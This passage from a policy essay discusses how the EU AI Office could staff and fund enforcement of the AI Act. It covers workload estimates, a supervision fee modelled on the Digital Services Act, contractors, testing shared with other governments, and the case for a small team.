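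The workload estimate provides a rough check on Pour Demain's figure of 160 staff for the enforcement units. If the safety unit kept its present share of the staff, it would have about 84 people and a capacity of 1,764 staff-weeks. Checking and testing all 30 releases while running two cases would take 1,716. So 160 looks about right if the EU wants an official test of every major release, and more than enough if it wants one only where there is reason for doubt. The Act does not require the office to test every model.

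### Making developers pay

Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms pay for their own supervision. Each year the Commission estimates the next year's costs and recovers them through a fee. For 2027 it expects to spend €40.4 million on staff and €18.2 million on other costs, including databases, computer systems and outside experts. After deducting a surplus of €15.7 million from 2025, it will collect €42.9 million.

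New York will do something similar under the RAISE Act, which makes large frontier developers pay a share of the new office's costs. The AI Act has no such fee for model providers, so legislators would have to add one. Enforcement and the promotion of AI also currently draw on some of the same funds. The Commission planned to pay for most of the extra staff from Digital Europe, a programme that funds AI projects, taking part of the money from the programme's AI budget.

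A fee would cost providers little. The Commission puts the yearly cost of a contract agent at about €135,000 and of an official at about €250,000, including overheads and social contributions. A staff of 160 would therefore cost between €22 million and €40 million. Split equally among ten providers, that is at most €4 million each, which is about 0.013% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €30 billion but 0.8% for one with €500 million. Charging by size would therefore be fairer.

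Legislators should not copy the Digital Services Act's platform fee unchanged, because the Act caps it at 0.05% of a provider's worldwide net income. An AI lab that spends more than it earns has no net income, so it would pay nothing, however much supervision it needed. A fee based on revenue would avoid this.

An office funded by the companies it supervises might go easy on them, but that risk seems smaller than with the Illinois audits because a provider could not withhold a compulsory fee or switch to a more lenient regulator.

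Fees do not solve the hiring problem. Part of the 2025 surplus arose because the Commission recruited platform staff later than planned. Jimmy Farrell, who works on EU AI policy at Pour Demain, told Politico that besides resources, the office needs competitive salaries, secure contracts and direct lines of communication. Changing the contracts may be the cheapest of these. A permanent post, or even a first contract of three years, would remove some of the risk for a specialist while keeping to the EU's pay scales.

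### Borrowing capacity

Contractors could quickly reduce the safety unit's workload. In the estimate above, if outside experts did half the work on ten evaluations, the unit would save 200 staff-weeks and could run two formal cases as well. The Commission would still need its own specialists to choose the tests and judge the results. Few outside evaluators are free of ties to providers.

Governments could also share the testing, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that the AI Office and AISI have overlapping mandates, and considered options for each shared task ranging from full collaboration to complete separation. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea also belong to an international network that is developing shared methods for AI evaluation. Within the EU, the cybersecurity agency ENISA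 supports the AI Office's parent department, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos.

AISI can share its testing methods with the Commission more easily than its results. A developer that voluntarily lets AISI test a model may object if the findings go to a regulator that can fine it, and might then show AISI less. The Commission could avoid this by running its own test with AISI's methods, which would save much of the preparation work.

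AI tools could take over some of the routine work. The Commission's advertisement lists tasks such as sorting incoming messages, tracking deadlines and spotting inconsistencies in what providers send. A model could do a first pass on these tasks and on the long records that AI agents produce during tests. But the best models come from the companies the office supervises. The office could hardly send one provider's trade secrets to a model running on a competitor's servers, and it would have to check whether a model was reliable when used to assess its own developer. An open-weight model on the Commission's own machines would deal with the first problem, but it would be less capable.

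### The case for a small team

A small office can still do a lot, because the AI Act makes providers do most of the testing and reporting. The AI Office sent questions to about 30 companies within a month of gaining its powers, with no new staff. Soares reported that Touzet of SaferAI cited the office's limited staff as a reason for its focus on the most capable models.

Occasional tests may also be enough to keep providers honest in their own reports. In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers re-checked only 20% of the auditors' readings. If the safety unit tested a random 20% of releases, or six a year, its work would take 756 staff-weeks, including the check on every report and two formal cases, which is just within its present capacity. The comparison is imperfect, since the experiment also changed how auditors were chosen and paid.

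This approach is weak because it relies on a few very good people. Sending 30 letters is quick, but somebody has to notice what is missing from the replies. Two formal cases would occupy eight of the unit's 38 people. If a couple of specialists then left for better-paid jobs, the office might have nobody who could tell whether a provider's test for biological risks was any good.
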